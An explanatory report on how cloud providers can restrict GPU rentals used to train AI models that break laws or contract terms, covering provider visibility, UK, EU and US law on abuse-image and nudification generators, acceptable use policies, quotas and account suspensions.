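# Restricting Cloud GPU Access for Training AI Models That Break Laws or Content Policies

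## Renting GPUs and what the provider can see

People and companies that want to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model without buying the hardware usually rent it from a cloud provider, a company that lets customers use the computers in its data centres over the internet. The most important hardware for AI is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip first designed for video game graphics. Restricting cloud GPU access means refusing, capping or ending a rental, either because the law bars the customer from having the chips or because the model being trained breaks a law or the provider's own rules. Governments impose some of these restrictions, and providers write others into their contracts. Enforcing them requires someone to notice a violation, and during training the provider is usually the only outsider who can. How much it can see depends mostly on which service the customer has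 bought.

### Training, fine-tuning and inference

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. The training software feeds the model a batch of examples, measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones, works backwards through the procedure to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. It repeats this batch by batch through the dataset. The complete computation is called a training run, and engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Using the finished model is called inference, and it leaves the weights unchanged.

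Nearly all of this arithmetic is the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Each multiplication splits into many small sums that do not depend on one another, and a GPU has thousands of simple processing units (cores) that work on them at the same time. Other chips, such as Google's TPUs, do the same job, and most of what follows applies to them too. A rented GPU is not proof of AI work, because graphics and scientific computing sometimes run on the same chips, as *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out.

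Few customers train a model from scratch. Many instead fine-tune an existing one, often one that anybody can download, by training it further on a smaller dataset to change what it does. Fine-tuning can be very cheap because someone else has already paid for the expensive original training. The cheapest common form is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Suppose one of the model's matrices, W, has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. LoRA leaves W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B (4,096 rows by 8 columns) and A (8 rows by 4,096 columns). The model then uses W + BA in place of W. Together, B and A hold 65,536 numbers, 256 times fewer than W. The result is a small add-on file that works only with the original model, and a single GPU is often enough to make it.

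### Who rents out GPUs

Three American companies dominate the overall cloud market. According to figures from the market-research firm Synergy, reported in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), Amazon Web Services (AWS) had 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each. Spending totaled $168 billion that quarter, but this includes storage and ordinary servers, so the shares are only a rough guide to who rents out GPUs.

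Chip ownership is another rough guide to shares of the rental market. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Not all of that is for rent, since Meta has no cloud division and Google keeps part of its capacity for its own products and research. Google holds about a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, and relies mostly on its own TPUs.

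Neoclouds are companies, smaller than the cloud giants, that rent out GPUs and little else. Among the best known are CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda and Crusoe. Neocloud revenue passed $25 billion in 2025, and fourth-quarter revenue was more than triple that of a year earlier, according to Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026). The total may include OpenAI and Anthropic, which Synergy treats as a related category. CoreWeave still had only 2% of the whole cloud market in Haranas's figures. Many lesser-known companies also rent out GPUs. In *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, the chip-industry analysts Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025) were tracking 209 GPU providers in November 2025, up from 124 in their firm's October 2024 survey.

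Some sellers own no GPUs. A reseller rents capacity from another company and rents it out again under its own name, while a marketplace such as Vast.ai matches customers with owners of machines, some of whom have only one to offer. The commercial directory viabandwidth's *State of GPU Cloud 2026 Q3* (2026) lists 588 GPU operators, of which 375 run their own hardware, 76 resell, 32 are marketplaces and 105 have not been classified. The directory counts companies, not chips, and the resellers and marketplaces may well account for a small part of the capacity. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that even Microsoft gets some capacity from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers.

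Reselling affects enforcement because it divides information that a single provider would otherwise have. The company with the machines can read the power meters, but its records show only the reseller as the customer. The reseller has the end customer's name and card number but may have no access to the hardware.

### What the provider sees, layer by layer

Cloud providers receive some information about customers whatever they buy. Heim and colleagues compared the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six of them. They found that providers commonly hold the customer's name, email address, phone number and payment details, and in some cases an identity document. Providers also commonly record the IP addresses and devices the customer uses to log in. A determined customer can fake much of this. Billing records are harder to fake because the provider knows how many chips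 of each type it supplied and for how many hours, and the customer has to request all the GPUs it uses.

Providers also collect telemetry, routine hardware readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use, to find faults rather than to police customers. Customers want faults found quickly because a large training run stops when one machine fails. Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026), in *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, put the restart alone at 10 to 15 minutes for the whole job, on top of the work lost since the last saved copy. When rating GPU clouds, they look for a dashboard showing power draw, fan speeds, temperatures, memory errors, GPU core activity and traffic on the links between chips and between machines. A provider may be able to infer from these readings what sort of job is running (workload classification), but not what the job is about.

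The most basic product is the bare machine, where the customer rents a whole physical computer and installs all the software, including the operating system. The provider has no software running underneath, but it supplies the electricity and controls the network, so it can measure power and traffic from outside. Readings from within the chip, such as how busy the cores are, become difficult to collect, according to Heim and colleagues.

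A virtual machine looks much the same to the customer, but the provider runs a program called a hypervisor beneath the customer's operating system. The hypervisor can divide one physical computer among several customers or manage a computer that has only one. It gives the provider some control and lets it collect more readings. By design, providers still do not normally inspect or keep the customer's code and data, although whoever controls a hypervisor could in principle copy the memory of the virtual machine above it. Confidential computing, which encrypts data while the chips are working on them, exists partly to prevent this.

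Bare-metal and virtual machines with GPUs both count as GPU instances because the customer chooses the software. With either, the provider might know that eight GPUs ran at full power for six hours without knowing whether they were processing chest X-rays or photographs of abused children.

With a hosted notebook, by contrast, the provider can technically read a good deal of the customer's work, because it runs the software that the customer types into. A notebook, such as Google's Colab, is a web page where the customer writes code in short blocks and runs them one at a time on a remote machine. The code passes through the provider's systems, and the provider often stores it. The provider can also read any training images that the customer uploads to its storage, but the code can instead fetch images from elsewhere and delete them afterwards. Whether the provider is allowed to read this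 material, and whether anyone there does, depends on the contract and the provider's own practice.

Providers see the most when they offer managed fine-tuning. The customer chooses a model and uploads a dataset, and the provider's software does the training. The provider has to handle the dataset in readable form, knows the starting model and settings, and usually stores the result. It can therefore check the data before the run and test the model afterwards. It still cannot see why the customer wants the model, or what happens to the model's outputs once they leave the service.

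The first two columns of the table below are based on Heim and colleagues, and the other two are inferred from how such services work. The entries describe the usual arrangement, without special encryption or an ongoing investigation.

| What the provider can see | Bare machine | Virtual machine | Hosted notebook | Managed fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account, payment, hours | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
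| Power draw, network volume | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Activity inside the GPU | Hard to collect | Often | Yes | Yes |
| Code | No | No | Technically readable | Yes, its own |
| Training data | No | No | Readable if stored with the provider | Yes |
| Finished model | No | No | Readable if stored with the provider | Usually |

A service's place in this table depends on who runs the training software, and the word "managed" in a product description is a poor guide to that. AWS's SageMaker HyperPod, for example, sets up and schedules large training jobs, but the customer still brings the training code. Nanos and colleagues note that customers typically pay more for it than for a plain instance, although the GPU machine underneath is the same. A customer with something to hide may therefore find that the plain instance is both more private and cheaper.

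### Three cases and four properties

Restrictions on cloud GPUs target three different situations. The first is a very large training run, in which a leading developer uses tens of thousands of chips or more for weeks or months to make one of the most capable models in the world. The second is a large rental to a customer whom the law bars from using such chips, largely regardless of what the model is for. The third is a small fine-tune, in which one person uses one GPU for a few hours to turn an ordinary image generator into one that produces illegal images, such as child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

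Much of the case for policing AI through hardware was made with very large training runs in mind. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) argue that computing power, or "compute", is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few firms supply it. They were writing about chips in general, and these properties apply unevenly to rented GPUs.

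Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips in one place and enough electricity to run them, so a cloud provider will notice a customer doing it. Leading developers do rent on this scale. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI mostly use capacity owned by cloud companies. Outsiders see far less than providers do. For *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins interviewed ten experts, including three from the largest cloud companies, and none was willing or able to say how many GPUs were in any given region. A small fine-tune is hard for even the provider to pick out, because its records show only one GPU rented for an afternoon, like thousands of other rentals that week.

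Compute is excludable, meaning that someone can keep a particular user from accessing it. Renting allows more control than selling, because a provider can close an account at any time, while a chip is hard to get back once sold. *Governing Through the Cloud* records that providers already close accounts routinely. But closing an account does not recover a model that the customer has already copied elsewhere, and it only hinders a customer who has no other source of compute. A developer that loses a cluster of tens of thousands of GPUs may be stuck for months, while someone making a LoRA file can continue on a gaming computer at home.

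The amount of computing a customer rents is the most reliable property the provider can see. Multiplying chips by hours gives GPU-hours, and multiplying that by the chip's top speed gives the maximum FLOP of any run the customer could have carried out. Twenty thousand GPUs rented for ninety days, for example, come to 43.2 million GPU-hours. The provider can calculate this for every customer from its billing records, without looking at anyone's files. But the total cannot distinguish a barred customer from a permitted one with an equally large order, and it is a weak sign of danger in small models. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. A limit low enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch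 many harmless ones.

Supply is most concentrated upstream of the cloud, where Nvidia leads in chip design, the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates manufacturing, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Few cloud providers can offer tens of thousands of linked GPUs to one customer, so a government could reach an understanding with all of them. Single GPUs are much easier to find. A customer whom AWS suspends over an abusive fine-tune can try hundreds of other companies, including marketplaces that rent out strangers' machines.

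## When training a model is itself illegal or forbidden

A provider can refuse or end a rental because of what the customer is training only if the training breaks a rule. Such rules come from criminal law, sanctions, AI regulation and the provider's own contract, and they prohibit different things. A new British offence covers making an illegal image generator, so it can apply during training. The European Union's new ban applies only once somebody releases the finished system or begins to use it.

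### Five grounds

Some data is illegal to possess. Possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is a crime in Britain, as in most countries, so a customer who copies this material to a rented machine has broken the law before any training starts. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that traces CSAM online, discovered in May 2023 that offenders were sharing a guide to building models from their own collections.

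The purpose of training can be illegal even when the data are lawful. For example, someone might fine-tune a model on lawful holiday photographs of a neighbour's child so that it produces sexual images of that child. The factsheet describes an anonymous web page, found by the IWF, with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of abuse.

Sometimes the law bars a provider from serving a customer, whatever the model is for. US companies may not supply services to anyone on the Treasury's main sanctions list, so a US provider that rents one GPU to a listed company breaks the law even if the company is training a model to sort parcels. Export controls on advanced chips also bar providers from serving some customers who are not on any sanctions list.

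Training a model can break the law because a required report or licence is missing. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the training compute reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. A developer that fails to do so breaks the Act, even though the same training run would be lawful with a notice.

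A provider's contract can forbid training that the law allows. For example, a model that makes explicit pictures of imaginary adults breaks none of the British, EU or American laws discussed below, provided its training data are lawful. A provider whose terms ban pornography can still close the customer's account.

A provider's ordinary account and billing records can help it spot a barred customer or an unreported large training run. But most small illegal fine-tunes are illegal because of their data or purpose, which these records do not reveal.

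### The British offence of making an abuse-image generator

Section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply "a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse (CSA) images, or for facilitating their creation. The offence is added to the Sexual Offences Act 2003 and carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

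The word "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. Model weights and LoRA files are both information in electronic form. A LoRA file cannot make a picture without its base model, but it does facilitate making one. "Adapt" fairly describes what fine-tuning does to a model.

CSA images include indecent photographs of children and "pseudo-photographs", which look like photographs however they were made. They also include "prohibited images of children", a category from an older statute that includes drawings and cartoons. The offence applies even if the generator has never produced any of these images and was trained only on legal data, so it covers the fine-tune on holiday photographs.

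The point during a training run at which the customer commits the offence is less clear. Training software usually saves copies of the weights at intervals, and an early copy may already be good enough to count as an adapted thing. Even if the provider closes the customer's account before then, the customer may already have committed a crime, because English law also punishes attempts that go beyond mere preparation.

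Most arguments in court will probably be about the words "for use for". The Act has no test for deciding what a thing is for, and the natural reading is that the maker's purpose counts. Prosecutors would have to prove that purpose with evidence such as the training images and their captions, the file name, or messages to buyers.

The defences fit this reading. A person who possesses or supplies a generator has a defence if they prove that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect it. This defence does not extend to making one, presumably because it is hard to make a tool for creating abuse images without knowing it. There are separate defences for work on preventing, detecting or investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies, and for the media regulator Ofcom and people assisting it with online safety. The exemptions for internet services mostly concern transmission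 and storage.

The offence covers acts by UK nationals and UK companies abroad if the same act would be an offence in England and Wales, so a British customer cannot avoid it by renting a machine in another country. If a company commits the offence, a director who consented to it or connived in it is also guilty.

Section 72 may not yet be in force. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing for police forces by the law firm DWF, but only some of its provisions took effect that summer. Under section 255 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the Secretary of State chooses the starting date for England and Wales. Northern Ireland and Scotland have matching offences in sections 73 and 74, with dates chosen by their own authorities. In late August 2026, the official online edition of the Act still marked all three offences as prospective,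 meaning not in force. Ministers may have set a date since then, so anyone relying on section 72 should check the latest commencement regulations.

According to the May 2026 factsheet, fine-tuned models of this kind were not themselves illegal in the UK. Police can still use the older offences on images, because people who fine-tune an image model normally generate test pictures to check the training, and making even one abuse image is a crime.

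### Nudification tools

The corresponding offence for images of adults, in section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, has been in force since 29 June 2026. It covers nudification tools, software that makes fake nude or sexual images of a real person. It is an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply a thing for use as a "generator of purported intimate images", and "thing" has the same wide meaning as in section 72. The maximum sentence is three years.

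Holder, a solicitor, sets out the statutory definition of a purported intimate image. It must look like a photograph or film of the person but not be merely a photograph or film of them, and it must appear to show an adult in an intimate state.

Unlike section 72, section 99 does not make possession alone an offence. A customer who downloads somebody else's nudification model to a rented disk has not broken section 99, but the person who trained it has. Section 99 also differs by specifying how to decide what a thing is for. The test is whether a reasonable person, looking at all the circumstances, would consider that the defendant made or supplied it for that use, so a developer who sincerely thinks of an "undress" feature as a joke can still be guilty.

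The last difference concerns safeguards. A defendant can escape conviction by proving that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from using the tool to make intimate images without the subject's consent. This is easier for a company that runs its model behind a website, because it can block uploads, demand proof of consent and close accounts. Somebody who publishes the weights gives up most of those controls, and would have to argue that few steps were reasonably available or that the safeguards built into the model were enough. The Home Office published guidance for police on the offence, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, on 15 October 2026.

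Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*, an offence of creating a purported intimate image of an adult, or asking someone else to create one, has applied since 6 February 2026. A customer who trains a nudification model and then tries it on a colleague's photograph without consent may commit one offence by training the model and another by using it.

### The EU ban

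*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which lists prohibited practices. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and the other covers systems that generate or manipulate CSAM. Both have applied since 2 December 2026, and the law firm Cooley notes that systems already on the market are not exempt. Violations fall under the Act's highest tier of fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

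The AI Act uses "provider" for the person or company that develops an AI system and brings it to market, and "deployer" for a professional user. Neither term means a cloud company, so this section uses "developer" instead of the Act's "provider" to avoid confusion.

For developers, the ban covers placing a system on the market and putting it into service, and it applies in two situations. In one, producing the forbidden material is the system's intended purpose. In the other, nobody need have intended it, but two conditions hold together:

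- The system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing features make the forbidden output reasonably foreseeable and reproducible, without significant technical modification.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that output reliably, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The test is narrower for deployers, who break the ban only if they use the system for the purpose of making such material, so an accidental output is not a violation.

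Training alone appears to fall outside these rules. Article 2(1)(a), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), ties a developer's duties to placing a system on the market or putting it into service. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before either step. Recital 12 of the amending regulation, part of the explanatory preamble, adds that the ban should not stop developers from building the technical ability to generate or manipulate images. Training counts in the foreseeability test only as evidence about a system the developer has released.

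The exclusion ends fairly early, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use. A company that trains a nudification model and uses it internally probably loses the exclusion, even if it has sold nothing. If police find the finished model on a rented disk before anyone has used or offered it, Article 5 does not apply, but in England the person who trained it has already committed the section 99 offence.

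Two more features of the AI Act make it poorly suited to small fine-tunes. Its definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity, as many of those who make abuse images for themselves do. Such a person has arguably also put the system into service for their own use, as a developer, but this is unsettled. The Act also treats a model as a component of an AI system, not a system in itself, so a lawyer could dispute whether a bare LoRA file on a sharing site is an "AI system", even though it is easily a "thing" in British law. National criminal law still applies in both situations, as recital 15 confirms, and laws against possessing abuse images will often be more useful to a prosecutor than Article 5.

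### The United States

Under US federal law, knowingly possessing CSAM is a crime (18 U.S.C. § 2252A), with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, or twenty in cases involving the youngest children. The definition includes computer-generated pictures that are indistinguishable from a real minor and pictures altered to show an identifiable one. The law therefore covers training sets that contain CSAM and many of a model's outputs. At the end of 2025, Congress had not made it a crime to train or possess a model that generates CSAM, though prosecutors could charge a customer with attempting to produce the images.

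The First Amendment makes a broader federal offence harder to write. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on sexual images that merely appear to show minors, because making them need not involve any child. Congress responded with a law against obscene images of this kind. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge that Steven Anderegg had broken that law by possessing AI-generated images at home, but let charges of producing and distributing them go ahead. The government appealed. If the Constitution protects private possession of some outputs, a ban on possessing the model that makes them would face a similar challenge.

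The main federal statute on intimate images of adults is the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. It criminalizes publishing such images, including realistic fakes, without the person's consent, but does not address training a model to create them.

Some states have gone further. In 2025, Tennessee made it a felony to knowingly produce, distribute or possess software designed specifically to create AI-generated CSAM, which is close to the British section 72. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or distributing an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes. "Develop" covers training, so the Texas rule applies before a system is released, unlike the EU's. But a developer who also had a lawful purpose can argue that the intent was not sole, and the penalties are civil fines that only the state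 attorney general can seek.

### Hard cases

Most image models start out as general tools. Suppose a company releases one for ordinary use and a stranger later fine-tunes it to make abuse images. Under section 72, the stranger has adapted the model for that use. The company made the model for a lawful purpose, even though it turned out to be helpful for making abuse images. The British government says in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". But the company's protection is its lawful purpose, because the factsheet does not bind a court and the Act does not exempt developers as a class.

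In the EU, the company's position depends on what counts as a "significant technical modification", which the regulation does not define. Fine-tuning could seem significant because it changes how a model behaves, or insignificant because one person can do it in an afternoon on one GPU. If a LoRA counts as significant, the company is responsible only for what its model does as released. Otherwise, a company that publishes weights may have to show that its safeguards survive fine-tuning that takes little compute, and such safeguards are much harder to build. Recital 12 helps open-source developers somewhat, because it requires corrective measures to be reasonable given how the developer released the system.

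A general model's training data can include illegal material even when the model's purpose is innocent. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to more than a thousand verified child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public index of billions of web pictures that developers had used to train image models. A developer who unknowingly downloads such images has illegal material on its disks. The US possession offence requires knowledge, so the developer's legal position changes once someone points the images out.

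A film studio might train a model on an actor's face, with written consent, to place it on a body double in a nude scene. This is lawful in the EU because the definition of the forbidden material requires a lack of consent. According to recital 12, a developer that supplies a tool intended for such scenes should distribute it in a way that lets users reliably collect and demonstrate the actor's consent. Under section 99, consent appears only in the defence, so the studio has on the face of it made a generator of purported intimate images and would have to prove that it took all reasonable steps against non-consensual use. Restricting access to the model and deleting it after production would help show this. Prosecutors have little reason to bring such a case, but a cautious studio's lawyers will want records. Consent does not help if the actor plays a character who looks under eighteen, because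 English law treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if it gives that impression.

Training a model to detect CSAM has a lawful purpose, and a detector is not a generator under section 72 or the EU ban because it produces a score, not a picture. The training images are still illegal to hold without a legal justification. British law has defences for work on preventing and detecting crime, and the new Act also lets the Secretary of State authorise organisations to possess abuse-image generators for testing. Recital 13 of the EU regulation mentions red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave, as a legitimate activity where the aim is to check compliance with the ban, but it does not mention building detectors. American federal law is stricter than either. Its statutory defence for possession covers only people with fewer than three images who promptly destroy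 or report them, so it doesn't help someone assembling a dataset. A detection project in the US therefore needs an arrangement, separate from its GPU rental, with an organisation that may lawfully handle the material.

Training on pirated books also uses tainted data for a lawful purpose, but the law treats it far more leniently. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in California ruled that training a language model on books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that obtaining pirated copies and keeping them in a permanent library was not. European law is stricter because its exception for text and data mining requires lawful access to the works. The location of the rented machines can also matter. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), a High Court case in London about an image model, Getty dropped its claim over the training because it lacked evidence that the training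 had taken place in the UK.

Copyright owners usually enforce these rights by suing for damages, and the model itself is not illegal to possess, as an abuse-image generator is under section 72. A provider that learns of a training run that uses pirated books may have no criminal offence to cite, and would more likely rely on a contract clause that forbids copyright infringement.

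## Contract terms, usage limits and suspensions

A provider can end a rental if the customer breaks its acceptable use policy, even if the customer has committed no crime. Every customer agrees to this policy, the part of the cloud contract that lists what customers may not do. The three largest providers' policies are short and general, and none mentions training a model. Free notebook services have more specific policies, and two have banned deepfakes by name. Providers also have controls such as GPU quotas and automatic warnings, which they seem to have built mostly to deal with fraud, cryptocurrency mining and hacked accounts.

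### What the policies forbid

AWS's one-page policy, last updated in July 2021, prohibits six uses of its services: illegal or fraudulent activity, violating the rights of others, encouraging violence or terrorism, promoting child sexual abuse, attacking computer systems, and sending spam (AWS, 2021). Copying CSAM to a rented GPU is plainly illegal activity, and so is training a nudification model in England. Where training such a model is not an offence, AWS would have to argue that the customer was violating the rights of the person in the pictures.

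Google Cloud's policy is more explicit about sexual images. It bans using the services for any "unlawful, invasive, infringing, defamatory, or fraudulent purpose" and gives non-consensual explicit imagery as an example. Because the ban covers purposes, it can apply to a training run before the model has produced any images. Google Cloud updates its policy more often than AWS does. The current version (Google Cloud, 2026) has already replaced one from February 2026, and it has a paragraph on AI agents but still nothing on training.

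Microsoft's policy for Azure and its other online services is closer to AWS's. It forbids use that breaks the law, violates other people's rights, or harms the service or its other users, but it does not address the customer's models.

None of the three bans lawful pornography, so a customer who rents a plain GPU instance to train a pornographic image generator on lawful data probably breaks none of their rules.

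All three companies have stricter rules for services in which they supply the AI. AWS, for example, has a separate responsible AI policy for its AI and machine-learning services, which forbids depicting a person's likeness without consent, including in non-consensual sexual imagery. The policy does not appear to cover a plain GPU instance, so the same fine-tune can break a specific rule in one AWS product and only a general rule in another. AWS can see more of the work in the products where the specific rule applies.

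Google's rules for Colab, its hosted notebook, are much more concrete. In April 2024, its *Frequently Asked Questions* page banned eight activities for all users, including cryptocurrency mining, password cracking, file sharing and "creating deepfakes". A second list applied only to free users and included "chess training". This is the only ban in any of these policies that names a kind of training, and it has nothing to do with harmful content, though training a chess program can occupy a GPU indefinitely.

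Molab, a newer service from marimo, lends GPUs to users of the company's notebook software. Its *molab restrictions on use* (2026) repeats seven of Google's eight bans almost word for word, including the one on deepfakes. It adds a ban on "creating any kind of subjectively problematic media content", which could cover the lawful pornography that the big clouds tolerate. This vague rule gives marimo wide discretion, but customers cannot tell in advance what it forbids. Molab may also end notebooks used for non-interactive jobs, which arguably include training runs left going overnight.

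| Service | Names training? | Most relevant bans | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | No | Illegal activity, promoting child sexual abuse, violating others' rights | Removing or disabling content or resources |
| Google Cloud | No | Illegal activity, child abuse, non-consensual explicit imagery | Suspension or termination |
| Microsoft Azure | No | Illegal use, violating others' rights | Suspension, normally after notice |
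| Colab (April 2024) | Only chess, on free sessions | Deepfakes | Ending the session, restricting future use |
| molab | No | Deepfakes, "subjectively problematic" media | Account ban without notice |

The AWS and Google Cloud policies also make customers responsible for other people's use of the service. An AWS customer may not "facilitate or allow others" to break the rules, and Google Cloud's policy explicitly applies to resellers. A reseller of Google's GPUs therefore breaks its contract if it lets its customers train nudification models, even if its own terms don't mention them. Google Cloud's *Policy violations FAQ* also requires companies whose main business is hosting other people's content or services to publish their own rules, give the public a way to report abuse, and deal with reports promptly. These clauses extend the policies to users the cloud provider has no direct dealings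 with, but the provider still relies on someone to tell it about a violation.

### Inspection and notice

AWS has a broader contractual right to investigate customers than to read their files. It may investigate any suspected violation of its policy, and customers agree to cooperate. But in its customer agreement, AWS promises not to access their content except to provide the service or comply with the law. Neither document gives AWS a general right to search training data on rented machines for violations, and a customer with a sensitive medical dataset would not accept one.

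When AWS finds a problem, it may consider under its policy whether the customer is able and willing to comply, and what processes the customer has for finding and removing forbidden material. A company that runs a large image site with moderators can therefore expect more patience than an individual who stores abuse images.

The usual procedure for forbidden content begins with a notice. Under AWS's service terms, the company tells the customer what it has found and may ask the customer to remove it. If the customer does nothing within two business days, AWS may remove the content, block access to it or suspend the service. AWS may skip the notice if it reasonably believes the content is illegal.

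Two business days gives a company's legal department little time to respond, but it is more than enough to finish a small fine-tune. A customer notified on Friday afternoon could finish a LoRA file that evening, copy it elsewhere and delete everything before AWS is entitled to act. The exception for illegal content closes this gap for CSAM, but not for a model that only breaks the provider's own rules. Azure's terms are broadly similar. Microsoft gives reasonable notice unless it believes it must suspend the service immediately, and it suspends no more than necessary.

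### Quotas and other limits

The first obstacle for a new customer is usually a quota, a cap on how much of a resource an account may use at once. AWS sets GPU quotas by region and counts them in virtual processors, the units of general computing power that come with each machine. Its published default for the main GPU families is zero, so a new customer who tries to start a GPU machine gets an error and has to request an increase. New Google Cloud projects also typically start with a GPU quota of zero, and customers on a free trial cannot attach GPUs.

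Quotas protect the provider's stock of chips and limit the damage from stolen credit cards and leaked passwords. They also give the provider a chance to ask questions, though how useful this is depends on the size of the request. One of the smaller AWS machines, with a single GPU that can fine-tune an image model, needs a quota of only 4 virtual processors, so AWS has little reason to examine the request closely. A machine with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips needs 192. A customer who wanted 20,000 H100s would need 2,500 such machines and a quota of 480,000, and would in practice negotiate a contract with AWS's sales staff long before requesting that quota.

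A provider that suspects payment fraud can freeze the account until the customer proves who they are. Under Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, a customer with a suspended billing account may have to submit documents or enter a verification code. These checks are meant to ensure that somebody pays the bill, so a customer who uses their own card to pay for an illegal fine-tune will pass them.

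Some providers refuse accounts from entire countries. Molab's list of barred places has 24 entries, including China, Russia, Iran and the occupied regions of Ukraine, and most are countries under a US arms embargo. The rule applies to accounts "originating from" these places, which suggests that molab's operator, marimo, looks at where the customer signs up or connects.

Free services also limit how long a session can run. Colab sessions generally last at most 12 hours, though the most expensive individual plan lets customers with enough credit run one continuously for up to 24 hours. Idle sessions end sooner. These limits make large training runs impossible on Colab, although a customer can save the weights before a session ends and continue from them in the next. A small fine-tune may need only one session.

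### From a warning to a closed account

Google Cloud describes its enforcement in more detail than most providers do. Its algorithms look for projects (Google's name for containers that hold a customer's machines, storage and settings) that appear malicious or seem to break the terms. When the algorithms flag a project, Google emails the owner the reason and instructions for fixing the problem. The owner has a limited time to fix it and explain what happened. In a security emergency, Google may suspend the project without warning.

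There are several levels of suspension:

- Suspending a project shuts down everything running in it and locks the owners out.
- Suspending a person's access to Google Cloud, for repeated violations across projects, leaves them with Gmail and other Google products.
- Suspending a billing account stops every project that it pays for.
- Disabling the whole Google account, for very serious violations or where the law requires it, cuts the person off from their email, photographs and stored files as well.

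These measures stop a customer's work but do not immediately delete it. Google marks a project for deletion after nine months of suspension and normally finishes deleting it about 30 days later, although it deletes some stored data much sooner. A customer who wants their data back in the meantime has to win an appeal.

Google does not suspend a project merely because one of several owners has lost their account, so it advises customers to give every project more than one owner. This protects a company from the misconduct of a single employee, but it also means that a shared training run can continue after Google closes an abuser's account, unless Google suspends the project too.

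Customers who appeal have to say what caused the problem, whether it was intentional and what they have done about it, but they do not have to show their code. Google's staff usually answer within two business days, according to the FAQ. However, Khaled_m (2025), in *No response to an appeal for a suspension of project*, complained on a Google forum of hearing nothing for more than eight days. Another customer, in *Google Cloud project suspension appeal*, reported submitting three appeals over 19 days without a reply and being unable to open a support case because the support page led back to the suspension notice. Neither case involved training, and two complaints are too few to establish how common such delays are, but a long wait is a risk for a small company whose only copy of a model is inside a suspended project.

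A leading developer would lose far more from a suspension. Stopping a run on 20,000 GPUs for eight days would lose 3.84 million GPU-hours. A provider would probably phone a customer of that size before suspending its access, and is unlikely to make it wait for a reply to a web form.

Google Cloud's page on abuse notices lists leaked passwords and keys, cryptocurrency mining, malware and phishing as examples of abuse, but it has no example of a customer training a forbidden model. Mining is the closest of these to AI training because it also keeps chips busy for long periods, and customers need Google's written approval before they do it. Google explains that a mining alert usually follows a break-in, so the account holder is often the victim of a thief who is running up the bill.

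### Colab and the deepfake ban

Google's Colab is the best-known case of a provider restricting GPU access because of what people were training. Between 14 and 24 May 2022, Google added "creating deepfakes" to Colab's list of forbidden activities. Business Insider India's *Google bans deepfakes on its machine-learning research product Colab* (2022) dates the change from archived copies of the page. Google made no announcement and changed none of the other entries. It did not need anyone's agreement, because Colab's users accept whatever restrictions the FAQ contains, and they still do under Google's additional terms (2024).

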